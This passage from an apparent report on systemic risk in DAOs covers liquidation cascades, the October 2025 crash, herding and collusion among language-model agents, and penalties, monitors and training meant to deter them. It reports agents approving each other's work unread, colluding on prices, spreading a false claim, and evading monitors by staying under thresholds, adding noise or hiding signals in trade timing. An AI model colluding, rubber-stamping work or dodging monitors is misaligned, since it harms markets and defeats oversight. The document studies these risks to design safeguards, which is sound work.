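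Speed may be the most important change. Arbitrum's delegates defeated the bought votes because they found out while they could still respond. A group of agents could agree on terms within minutes and vote just before the poll closes. They could then form a different group for the next vote, so the repeated pattern that usually exposes a voting bloc might never appear. Opposing agents could react just as quickly, but only if they still had votes to cast. Voters in Arbitrum's Security Council election can't change their votes, so delegates who vote early can't respond to a coalition that forms late.

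## How losses and errors spread between organisations

DAOs can also harm one another when nobody is colluding or buying votes. The 2022 attack on Rari's lending pools, for example, cost two other DAOs about $21 million. Losses can even spread between organisations that have no money in one another when several of them sell the same asset, rely on the same false price, or use agents that copy each other's choices and mistakes. The evidence comes mostly from company-run crypto exchanges and experiments with AI traders, so applying it to DAOs takes some inference.

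### How forced sales feed on themselves

Suppose each 1% fall in the price of ALD makes Birch, the lender, sell some borrowers' collateral, and these sales lower the price by a further 0.3%. That second fall forces more sales, which lower the price by another 0.09%, and so on. If k is the further fall that each 1% fall causes, and k is below 1, the falls add up to

total fall = first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall / (1 − k)

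With k at 0.3, a 1% fall becomes 1.4%.

Now suppose two other DAOs lend against ALD in the same way and sell in the same market. All three have a k of 0.3, which adds up to 0.9, so a 1% fall becomes 10%. Each DAO could still pass its own stress test, because a test that includes only its own sales predicts a fall of 1.4%. Adding the extra falls from all three tests to the original 1% gives only 2.3%, because the tests leave out the sales that each DAO's sales force on the others.

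If k is exactly 1, every round of sales causes another round of the same size, and the formula gives no finite total. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last. The price stops falling only when the forced sellers have little left to sell or enough buyers arrive.

The size of k depends on how much selling each price fall forces and how far each sale moves the price. Suppose Birch has to sell $15,000 of ALD for every 1% fall in the token's price, through a constant-product pool holding $10 million each of ALD and dollars. That sale is 0.15% of the pool's ALD and lowers the price by about 0.3%, so k is 0.3. If liquidity providers withdraw 70% of the pool, the same sale lowers the price by about 1%, and Birch's sales alone bring k to 1. A stress test based on the pool's size on a calm day would miss this increase.

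The value of k also changes as the price falls. If many borrowers took out loans at about the same time, a 10% fall might force almost no sales, but a further 1% fall might force a great many.

Feedback of this kind doesn't require loans. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large fund used a program that sold share-index futures at a pace equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the futures and quickly resold them to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Automated trading made the fall worse, although the market was already turbulent that day.

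### The crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, according to CoinGecko. Bitcoin's price fell by more than $10,000 within minutes, writes Molly White, the author of a crypto newsletter. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that a record $19 billion of leveraged positions disappeared that day. A leveraged position is a bet larger than the trader's own money, and an exchange closes it when the trader's collateral runs low. The $19 billion is the size of the bets, so the traders' own losses were probably much smaller.

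The best measurement of the feedback comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) used these records to estimate how many dollars of further forced sales each dollar of forced sales caused. This ratio plays the same role as k. It was 0.03 on the day before the crash and peaked at about 0.2 between 20:50 and 21:20 UTC. A ratio of 0.2 would make the total about a quarter larger than the initial shock.

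A second estimate gives a ratio of 0.12, by comparing the $644 million of forced sales that reached the market in that half hour with the $733 million that had reached it by the end of the cascade. This method probably understates the feedback, because it treats all sales in the first half hour as the initial shock, and some of them must have triggered others.

Hyperliquid also kept many forced sales off the market. Its backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions, absorbed 63% of forced sales after 20:50. In the worst minute, it took $576 million of the $641 million. If all the forced sales had gone to the market and moved the price as much per dollar as those that did, the peak ratio would have been about 0.5, enough to double the initial shock. This rough calculation suggests that the low ratio was partly due to the exchange's design.

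These figures cover one exchange. Garcia Seuma notes that the feedback between exchanges, which share a market price, has not been measured. That feedback could have been much larger. Five exchanges with a ratio of 0.2 each would have a combined ratio of 1 if sales on each moved the shared price as much as sales on Hyperliquid did, though more exchanges would also bring more buyers. An exchange could therefore look safe by itself for the same reason that Birch does.

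The formula explains the mechanism better than it predicts crashes. Across 157 market episodes, the ratio before the episode did not predict how much the initial selling would grow. In markets with many positions close to liquidation, each dollar of sales tended to move the price less, so the two parts of the ratio largely cancelled out. The size of the shock, the positions exposed to it and the withdrawal of buyers seem to matter more.

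There was little warning in the price either. A market close to a tipping point should take longer to settle after small disturbances. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier paper by Garcia Seuma, found this slower recovery in only 4 of 39 versions of a test on the October crash. DAOs vote slowly, so they would need protection in place well before a crash.

### How a backstop passes losses on

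Protecting one exchange can also spread losses to others. When failing positions use up an exchange's insurance fund, the exchange closes winning positions to balance its books, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), by Tarun Chitra, reports that several exchanges did this at once on 10 and 11 October. On Hyperliquid, the closed positions totalled about $2.05 billion, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026).

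Many of the winning positions were hedges. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, might own $10 million of ether and hold a $10 million bet that ether will fall, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If an exchange closes the bet during a crash, the firm keeps its profit so far but has no protection against further falls. It then has a reason to sell its ether, perhaps on another exchange, or to stop buying. The Unhashed newsletter *Crypto's liquidity crisis isn't over* cites a report in which the exchange BitMEX blames such closures for a global decline in liquidity through the rest of 2025. BitMEX competes with the exchanges involved, but its explanation fits how hedges work.

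Losses can also spread within a single account. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points to unified margin, where the same collateral backs all of a trader's positions. A loss on one coin can then force the sale of another that has not fallen.

Almost every step of the crash involved automated trading. Exchanges' software closed positions as soon as collateral ran low. According to MEXC's account of a report by Binance, the largest crypto exchange, market makers' risk controls automatically withdrew their offers. These programs followed fixed rules, and the main explanations of the crash don't involve language-model agents. Exchange records don't show what kind of software placed an order, so some such agents may have been trading that day.

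### False prices

A wrong price can force sales even if the asset has kept its value. Binance customers could use the dollar stablecoin USDe as collateral. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* explains that Binance valued USDe using only trades on its own exchange. When buyers there disappeared, the price fell to $0.65.

Suppose a borrower puts up 100 USDe as collateral for a $60 loan, and the lender sells the collateral if its value falls below $72. If USDe drops to $0.65 on the exchange the lender uses for prices, the collateral appears to be worth $65, so the lender sells about 92 tokens to recover the $60. If USDe is still worth $1 elsewhere, the borrower loses $32 to a pricing error. Selling on the same exchange also lowers the price further, which can trigger the sale of the next borrower's collateral.

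Binance paid about $283 million to users hurt by the mispricing of USDe and two other tokens, but the mispricing was probably not the main cause of the crash. According to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and the severe mispricing occurred after 21:36. Cryptonewz (2026) reports Binance's claim that about 75% of liquidations came before the errors. Binance has an interest in this account, but records from Hyperliquid, a competitor, support the timing. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced sales that reached the market after 20:50 had taken place by 21:20.

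According to Binance, about a quarter of liquidations happened during or after the mispricing, and it accepts that the errors contributed to some of them. According to CoinGecko, the large exchanges were still publicly blaming each other nearly four months later.

A shared oracle could cause the same problem in several DAOs at once. Suppose an oracle wrongly reports that ALD has fallen by 5%, and three lenders with a combined k of 0.9 all rely on it. Their first round of sales would lower the real price by about 4.5%. Correcting the oracle would then change little, because the sales would have brought the real price close to the reported one, and the lenders couldn't reverse them.

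An oracle can filter out brief errors by averaging prices over time. If ALD trades at $5 and a false price of $4 appears for three minutes, an hourly average falls only to $4.95. But averaging also makes the oracle slower to reflect real price changes. If ALD falls to $4 and stays there, the average is still $4.50 half an hour later, so Birch would value its collateral at 12.5% above the market price and might lend too much against it.

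Averaging would not have been enough for Binance's errors, which lasted about 40 minutes. Comparing prices across exchanges should work better when only one exchange has an error, and AMBCrypto reports that Binance has since improved its use of outside prices. However, comparing prices gives little protection when all the exchanges are short of buyers.

### How rational agents ignore their own evidence

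Agents can spread a mistake by copying each other, even without a wrong price or a forced sale. In an information cascade, each agent sees what earlier agents chose and reasonably gives those choices more weight than its own evidence. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed the theory in 1992.

Suppose agents decide one at a time whether Birch is a safe place to deposit money. Each privately inspects Birch, and the inspection has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. Each agent sees earlier agents' choices but not their findings. An agent with equally strong evidence on both sides follows its own inspection.

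1. The first agent finds Birch safe and deposits.
2. The second agent also finds Birch safe and deposits.
3. The third agent finds a problem. But the first two choices reveal two favourable inspections, which outweigh one unfavourable one, so it deposits too.
4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have deposited whatever it found, so the third deposit tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third agent and makes the same choice.

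Everyone after that also deposits. A thousand deposits provide only as much information as two inspections, though they might look like overwhelming evidence that Birch is safe.

If the first two agents choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the third. A cascade therefore begins with two matching choices, which are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is

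0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

If 101 agents inspected Birch independently and voted, the majority would almost never be wrong. Agents in a cascade have as much information between them, but most don't share theirs.

Such a cascade should also be fragile because it depends on so little evidence. A published audit more reliable than a couple of inspections could reverse it. The cascade would last longer if agents wrongly treated every earlier deposit as a separate inspection, as the moderator in the faulty-phone experiment seemed to do with repeated opinions.

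### Herding by language-model agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cascades correct themselves. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four to read, and decided which of those to recommend. Some groups worked independently. In others, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and half of these groups saw the most popular songs listed first. The study covered 13 models and 168,480 agents, and all agents in a group ran on the same model.

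The counts strongly influenced the agents that saw them. Averaged across models, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's did in a similar experiment, or four times as far when the list was ordered by popularity. For all 13 models, in groups of 720 with ordered lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than independent agents' opinions did.

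Cascades among the AI agents also rarely corrected themselves. With ordered lists, the agents' later choices were, on average, about as far from independent opinion as their earlier ones. In 15 of 16 groups of people, later choices were closer to independent opinion than earlier ones.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics. The experiment also concerns taste, so it can't show whether agents were reasonably learning from others or simply conforming. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result with ordered lists. The 13 models tested did not include the strongest current ones. But groups of more capable models did not always correct themselves.

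Agents have also herded in a market with real money. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a 21-day event run by their company, in which 3,505 agents, all using the same Qwen model, traded 12 tokens with their owners' ether. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not message each other, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price trend that the next agents saw. The shared model and similar prompts probably added to the effect.

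Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. The agents made roughly 300,000 transactions, or about eight per token every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time could easily be ordinary trading. The largest cascade is less likely to be ordinary trading, with 438 sales of one token at a typical interval of 9.5 seconds.

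The agents did not always trade in the same direction. In 92.9% of trades, another agent took the opposite side of the market in the same token within a five-minute window. Differences in owners' instructions and existing holdings seem to have produced some variety, even though the agents shared a model. But the figure is weak evidence that buying and selling were balanced, because a window with 400 sales and one purchase would also count.

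### When agents can talk

Agents that exchange messages can copy each other's reasons as well as trades. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 200 agents that traded US shares at live prices from 1 to 9 October 2026, each with an imaginary account of $100,000. The agents used four models and worked in groups of ten. Some groups were isolated, while others shared a message board or read each other's notes.

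In two of the four models, agents in most communicating groups had more overlap in their shareholdings than isolated agents did. Isolated DeepSeek agents had 14% of their accounts in common on average, compared with 30% to 40% in the communicating groups. Agents could also choose the same shares without copying each other. Every agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, including those that could not communicate, bought shares in the chip maker TSMC.

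Communicating agents also sold together more often. In their groups, 40% to 91% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same share, compared with 14% to 53% in isolated groups. Part of the difference may reflect the communicating agents' more similar holdings. Each combination of model and set-up also had only one group, so a group's particular history could explain some of its result.

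Fayaz and colleagues used the order in which agents started each morning to test the effect of a single message. An agent that could see a colleague's new post was 7 percentage points more likely to reuse its wording, but the post had no clear effect on that morning's trades. Trading rules spread over several days instead. On one board, all ten agents adopted a colleague's rule for cutting their holdings of chip makers within two trading days. A monitor that looked only for immediate copying could miss this slower influence.

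A false report spread much faster. On 6 October, one agent found a retrospective report about a March attack in Kuwait and described the attack as new. A second agent repeated the claim 2 minutes and 20 seconds later, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth checked the date and published a correction 7.5 minutes after the original post. The first agent received the correction the next day but kept describing the attack as new until the study ended. For a correction to take effect, agents therefore also need to update the notes they act on.

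Other errors affected orders, as when one agent wrongly posted that Bank of America's shares were hitting new lows for the day and two others submitted orders to reduce their holdings before another agent checked the price. The same study found that agents stated claims with more certainty when they summarised them, including when an isolated agent summarised its own research. Communication between agents spread the more certain version to more decision-makers.

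Because these were case studies, they don't show how often agents pass on errors. The accounts were also imaginary, so the agents' sales could not lower the price for anyone else. If DAOs' agents sold together in a real market, they could start the forced-sale loop described above.

Agents can also make the same error without copying one another. In a test before the event that Barton and colleagues studied, a token's price collapsed because the rules were about to eliminate it. Its holders were due compensation, but the agents focused on the falling price and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Correcting one agent would not have helped the rest. The company solved the problem by explaining the compensation more clearly in the prompt all the agents shared.

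### Trading against mispricing

Automated agents can also steady a market by buying ALD when it falls below its value, to profit when the price recovers. These purchases limit the fall, which the formula represents as a lower k. If each 1% fall attracts enough buying to raise the price by 0.2%, the three lenders' combined k drops from 0.9 to 0.7, and a 1% shock causes a total fall of 3.3% instead of 10%.

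*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard market experiment that often produces price bubbles among people, run with language-model agents. The agents traded an asset with a known value and mostly kept its price near that value, with only small bubbles, but they used less varied strategies than people do. The result may not carry over to governance tokens such as ALD, because nobody can tell the agents what those tokens are really worth. Agents that agree on a wrong value could keep the price wrong for longer.

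Both effects appeared in October 2025. Hyperliquid's backstop bought heavily when others were selling, and The Defiant reports that it made over $40 million. Elsewhere, traders who wanted to buy at low prices met practical obstacles. High Ethereum fees delayed trades between exchanges, according to MEXC, and Binance's system for moving money between accounts was impaired for about half an hour. Agents that trade against mispricing therefore reduce small shocks but may stop trading during large ones. Losing them does the most damage when k is close to 1, because the total fall grows so quickly as k approaches that value.

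### What dampens a cascade

Spare collateral delays forced sales. Suppose a lender sells the collateral for a $100 loan once its value falls below $120. A borrower who starts with $150 of collateral can withstand a 20% fall in its price, and one who starts with $200 can withstand a 40% fall. A larger fall can still force sales, and the lender then has more of the asset to sell if the borrower started with $200 of collateral.

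Each DAO also has too little reason to require more collateral. Suppose Birch lowers its k from 0.3 to 0.2 by making fewer risky loans. The fall in its own stress test shrinks only from 1.43% to 1.25%, which may not seem worth the lost business. But the three lenders' combined k drops from 0.9 to 0.8, which cuts the total fall from 10% to 5%. Most of the benefit goes to others, so the lenders would need to agree on a common standard or share the cost.

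Using different models helps if they react differently to the same news. In the trading study by Fayaz and colleagues, agents on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their accounts in a broad index fund, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek agents with the same brief. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave some simulated traders a tendency to follow the majority. This made Qwen agents adopt the majority's trading style sooner, but had little effect on the other models. Neither study tested mixed groups. As with correlated votes, a mixture helps less if the models make the same errors, and communication could make them more alike.

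Agents can keep some variety in their choices by forming a view before they see what others have done. If the first 11 agents in the earlier cascade example choose without seeing each other's choices, and everyone later follows their majority, the chance of a wrong outcome falls from about 16% to 8%. Examining more options also helps. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the groups followed the early favourites less, although they still herded.

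Some agents tried to protect their own group. On the Claude Opus board where one agent warned against everyone making the same trade, members staggered some of their selling prices to avoid selling at once. Yet all ten members moved their automatic selling price for TSMC to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. In a real market, one fall to $440 could have triggered all eight sales.

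Delays give buyers time to arrive and agents time to check facts. If agents had waited ten minutes before acting on a colleague's report, the Kuwait correction would have appeared in time. Slowing forced sales is riskier, because a lender could lose more if the price keeps falling. On a public blockchain, other traders might also see the sales coming and sell first. Delays seem most useful when a price or report may be false, and spare collateral seems to protect better against a real fall in value. Trading pauses and other imposed safeguards can supplement both delays and collateral.

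## Rules, monitoring and penalties

Spare collateral and delays limit the damage from a crash, whatever caused it. To prevent deliberate collusion, a DAO also has to make it unprofitable. A penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance that a monitor catches the agent in a given round, S is the penalty, and G is the agent's gain from colluding for that round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base *Institutional AI* on this condition. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm gains 50 a round by colluding. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 500 to make collusion a losing strategy. A firm that colludes until the monitor catches it lasts ten rounds on average and gains 500, so a smaller fine would leave it ahead.

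False alarms raise the fine needed to deter collusion. Suppose the monitor also fines an honest firm by mistake in 2% of rounds. Only the 8-point difference between the detection and false alarm rates now deters collusion, so the fine has to exceed 625, and an honest firm loses an average of 12.50 a round. If the false alarm rate is 8%, the fine has to exceed 2,500, and an honest firm loses an average of 200 a round, half its profit.

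The penalty also has to reach whoever colluded. An agent that can abandon its wallet and start again under a new name loses only what it leaves behind, such as a deposit or a good reputation. If that is worth 300, raising the fine above 300 has no further effect, and the monitor has to catch the agent in at least one round in six. Some acts bring in the whole gain at once, as the takeovers of Build Finance and Beanstalk did. No realistic deposit would have deterred those attackers, so a DAO has to block such acts in advance.

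### Fines compared with a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in the market-division game of Lin and colleagues, where two firms make two products and each firm can make one of them more cheaply. Agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each agent saw the last 30 rounds of prices, outputs, market shares and profits, and kept its own notes.

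The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's prompt banned collusion and market division, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, one program watched the market and another imposed penalties from a published schedule.

The monitoring program compared the firms' outputs with fixed thresholds and used no language model. It looked for a firm that specialised in one product, a product that one firm dominated, and outputs that moved together or hardly varied. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend the firm from the market for several rounds. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Every round, the agents saw a notice with their status and advice on how to recover.

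The outcome was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. With the costs and demand that Lin and colleagues used, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. In the original experiment, the firms often made about 80 and 5, which would count as severe.

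| Tier | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

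The threat of a fine did not make most agents follow the rules from the start. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run, but suspended firms only 12 times. The agents seem to have changed their behavior more in response to penalties than in anticipation of them. Correcting agents after a violation is acceptable when each violation does a little harm, as with prices, but much less so when a single vote can empty a treasury.

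The experiment probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor and the outcome measure use the same two statistics. An agent that learned to keep its specialisation below the threshold would avoid fines and also appear less collusive, even if buyers still paid too much. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that fall. The enforced regime also gave agents feedback through new notices every round, while the written ban never changed, so some of the improvement may come from the notices. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would have helped separate the effects of the two.

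### More firms and more organisations

The test covered only two firms, and its fines might work less well in a market with more firms. In the two-firm example, a colluding firm earns 450 a round, so a fine equal to its whole profit deters collusion if the monitor detects it in at least 11% of rounds. With ten firms, each would earn 90 a round by colluding and 29.75 by competing, so the same fine deters collusion only if the monitor detects it in at least 67% of rounds. A 35% fine would be 31.50, less than the 60.25 each firm gains by colluding, so it could not deter collusion even if the monitor detected it every time.

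A fixed fine avoids this problem, but at a 10% chance of detection it would have to exceed 602.50, or about 20 rounds of a competing firm's profit. Some firms could not pay it.

Monitoring is also harder across organisations. The program in the experiment monitored the whole market, but a trade of favours may be split between DAOs. Suppose the shared delegate supports a grant to Cedar in an Alder vote, and Cedar's members later help the delegate's operator win a contract with Birch. Alder's records show an ordinary vote and Birch's show an ordinary contract. Anyone can combine these public records, but they first have to work out who owns which wallets.

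A DAO may also prefer not to check whether its agents collude. If Birch's fee agent colludes with a rival's agent, Birch's members earn more because its borrowers pay higher fees. The members therefore have little reason to punish the agent, though they would have good reason if it cheated them.

### What cartel law offers

Competition authorities face similar problems with companies. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance measures such as independent oversight.

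Leniency can work even when outside detection is weak. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose a colluding agent faces a fine of 1,000, and the monitor has a 5% chance of discovering the collusion on its own. The expected fine for staying silent is 50. If the agent also estimates a 20% chance that its partner will confess first, the expected fine rises to 240. Confessing first avoids the fine but gives up future gains from colluding.

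Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first agent that hands over its logs, or paying separate agents a bounty for reporting collusion. Both ideas could backfire, because agents might file false reports against competitors or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Leniency also depends on colluders distrusting each other, which copies of one model may have little reason to do.

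A related proposal by Banerjee (2023) protects an agent that breaks a cartel by cutting its price. If the others retaliate, a fund tops up the agent's income. Retaliation would no longer deter the agent, so the cartel should collapse without the fund paying anything. But sellers that already coordinate could stage a price war to collect the money.

Market designers can instead make collusion harder to sustain. Sealed bids stop bidders from watching and punishing one another, and delaying or combining market data has a similar effect. In a DAO, hiding votes until a poll closes would make tacit coordination harder, but it might also have concealed the purchased votes that Arbitrum's delegates defeated in 2025.

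Idowu and colleagues identify four difficulties in applying these methods to AI agents.

- **Attribution.** It is hard to trace a collusive result to a particular agent, developer or training run.
- **Changeable identity.** A developer can alter a penalised model by 1% and release it under a new name. Whether this is still the same agent is partly a matter of convention, so any rule has to choose a definition.
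- **The line between cooperation and collusion.** Agents trained on the same data may act alike without coordinating, and some coordination is useful. A monitor needs to know what competition would look like, which is often unclear in a new kind of market.
- **Adaptation.** Agents may learn what triggers a penalty and add noise, rotate their tactics or move their signals into the timing of trades. Random audits help because an agent can't predict when to behave.

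Changeable identity seems the most serious of these for DAOs, because a new wallet costs almost nothing. A DAO could penalise the operator instead of the wallet, but only if it knows who the operator is.

Researchers have not tested most of these proposals directly on language-model agents. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms. When the algorithms' learning rule included a penalty, collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew. A DAO could add such a penalty to its own pricing algorithm, but not to a competitor's.

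### Training agents to refuse

PROVE, the training method of Luo and colleagues, changes the agent rather than its surroundings. It addresses the kind of collusion described earlier, in which two agents approve each other's work without reading its full log, so the results don't directly concern price fixing.

Penalising bad approvals is a surprisingly weak remedy, because the unread work is correct 87% of the time. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and approving bad work costs a further λ points. Without the log, an agent whose partner is right with probability q still does better by approving if

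λ < (4q − 2) / (1 − q)

The extra penalty has to exceed about 11 points at q = 0.87 and 196 points at q = 0.99, so unchecked approval becomes more tempting as agents become more competent.

PROVE's reward for a verdict depends on whether the agent had evidence for it. An agent with the full log gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for an incorrect verdict. Without the log, an agent gains nothing for rejecting the work and loses a point for approving it, even if the work turns out to be correct. Luo and colleagues also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, because agents got worse at those tasks in a version without this reward.

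Training on 192 interactions cut the share of episodes in which both agents approved without the log from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success barely changed, falling from 87.0% to 86.5%. The effect held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the limit on message length. When one trained agent worked with an untrained one, both approved without the log in 8.5% of episodes. Where two approvals are required, training one reviewer may therefore prevent most violations.

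The trained agents still sometimes wrote themselves notes arguing for a looser rule. When told that a rejection was wrong, they wrote such a note 32% of the time, down from 78% before training. They acted on only 9% of these notes, down from 72%. A monitor that read only the notes would have overestimated the remaining problem.

A DAO could use this method for agents that approve payments to contractors, provided something outside the agents' control can confirm that the evidence arrived. It would be harder to use for votes on strategy, where no simple check shows whether a voter had enough evidence. Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents in a single environment, so it is unclear how well the training would work in a large group.

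### What safeguards cost

Safeguards also burden agents that do nothing wrong. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measures this burden in a simulated market with scripted agents, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The simulation estimates the probability that each transaction is harmful. In the table below, the harm score is the average of this probability over accepted transactions, and welfare is the agents' combined payoff. Each row changes one safeguard and keeps the others fixed.

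| Safeguard | Setting | Harm score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on transactions | None | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Random audits | None | 0.299 | 112 |
| | Half of transactions | 0.300 | 107 |
| Fading of reputations | None | 0.292 | 118 |
| | 30% per period | 0.303 | 108 |
| Freezing agents whose harm exceeds a limit | Limit of 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | Limit of 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
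| | Limit of 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Only the freeze clearly reduced harm at a middle setting, and a stricter limit was worse on both measures. In another scenario, agents that stayed just below the limit produced the highest welfare of all but also a harm score of 0.353. Idowu and colleagues warn about this kind of adaptation.

The abstract's claim that strict governance cuts welfare by over 40% without improving safety is based on an unfair comparison. The strict scenario had seven agents, one of them hostile, while the baseline had five, none hostile. The stakes of each transaction also differed. Keeping the harm score at 0.300 with a hostile agent present could be a modest success.

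A second headline result has a similar problem. When agents had to pay for the harm they caused to others, welfare fell from 262 to −68, while the harm score stayed the same. Judging from these figures, welfare seems to include only the agents' own payoffs. If so, it omits harm to outsiders when the agents pay nothing for it, and subtracts that harm twice when both parties to a transaction each pay for all of it. Subtracting it once gives a welfare of about 97 in every version.

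More importantly, the scripted agents never change their behaviour to avoid a penalty, so audits could impose costs but not deter anyone. Harm fell by 34% in a companion simulation that combined these charges with a standard, adjusted over time, for accepting transactions. The table helps estimate how much friction a safeguard causes, but it provides little evidence of whether the safeguard works on agents that learn.

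In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that such system-wide safeguards deserve more attention because very general abilities may appear in groups of specialised agents before any single agent has them. Testing each agent separately would then miss the most capable system. They propose adding audits, reputations and oversight to insulated agent markets like those in *Virtual Agent Economies*. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the proposal also calls for lasting cryptographic identities, tamper-proof records, and smart contracts that check whether agents have kept to their tasks.

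DAOs already have the permanent records and the smart contracts, but they mostly lack lasting identities and closed borders.

### Measures a DAO can adopt

There is little evidence on how well particular safeguards work in DAOs, so the examples here show how each could help and what drawbacks it might have.

An **execution delay** gives members time to examine a decision before it takes effect. Algithami stresses that checks must come before a blockchain transaction because nobody can reverse it afterwards. A waiting period before members can vote with new tokens also makes borrowed votes more expensive. Borrowing $100 million for a single transaction may cost almost nothing, but borrowing it for a week at 10% a year costs about $192,000. But delays also hold up urgent repairs. Arbitrum avoids this by giving its Security Council emergency powers, though those powers also give people a reason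 to buy council seats.

A delay also helps only if somebody can cancel the decision or withdraw their money in time. For routine payments, a DAO might do better with spending limits, which stop a transaction even if nobody notices it.

A **cap on an agent's votes** limits the damage from one faulty or corrupt agent. In the earlier example, Cedar and the shared delegate cast 11 million of Alder's 20 million votes. Capping the delegate at 1 million leaves them with 9 million of 18 million, which is exactly half and no longer a majority. But limiting one large voter can strengthen another, and here Cedar's share rises from 40% to 44%. The cap also lowers turnout, which makes it harder to reach a quorum. The delegate can evade the cap by splitting its votes between wallets unless Alder can tell that they have the same operator.

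A deposit gives the DAO something to take from an agent that breaks the rules. If a delegate could gain $50,000 from a corrupt vote and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the deposit has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. At 5% interest, locking up that much costs the delegate $25,000 a year, which would keep out most small operators. Raising the chance of detection to 50% reduces the required deposit to $100,000, so better monitoring could make honest participation cheaper.

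The DAO also has to decide who can seize the deposit. A simple majority might use this power against its opponents. A safer rule limits automatic seizure to violations that a contract can verify, such as spending above a limit, and sends disputed cases to an independent panel. People may then try to bribe the panel, so its members may need deposits too.

An **identity registry** can make it harder for an agent to discard its history. Besides the identity and reputation registries mentioned earlier, ERC-8004 has a registry for checks of agents' work. Xia and colleagues also describe ERC-8126, a standard that gives agents a risk score from 0 to 100. Registration alone achieves little, because an agent with a bad record can register again. The DAO has to make a good history valuable, for instance by limiting new agents to small votes for their first six months. Such limits also slow down honest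 newcomers, and making a good history valuable gives agents a reason to inflate each other's ratings. The agents in the PROVE experiment learned to approve each other's work without any plan to do so, which suggests that ratings agents give one another may be unreliable.

**Disclosure of votes held in other DAOs** would show members that the shared delegate has 3 million votes in both Alder and Birch. They could then ask it to abstain from votes on deals between the two. Disclosure takes little effort, but it reduces privacy and gives bribers a list of influential voters. Delegates with something to hide are also the most likely to leave out a wallet. Alder could require a deposit from each delegate and, if somebody proves an omission, confiscate it and pay that person part of it.

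A **trading pause** helps against false prices but can be costly if the fall is real. Suppose Birch pauses sales when the collateral for a $100 loan is worth $120. If the price falls another 25% before sales resume, the collateral is worth $90 and Birch loses $10. Traders who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it begins. Birch can pause only its own contracts, so traders could still sell ALD on Alder's exchange or elsewhere.

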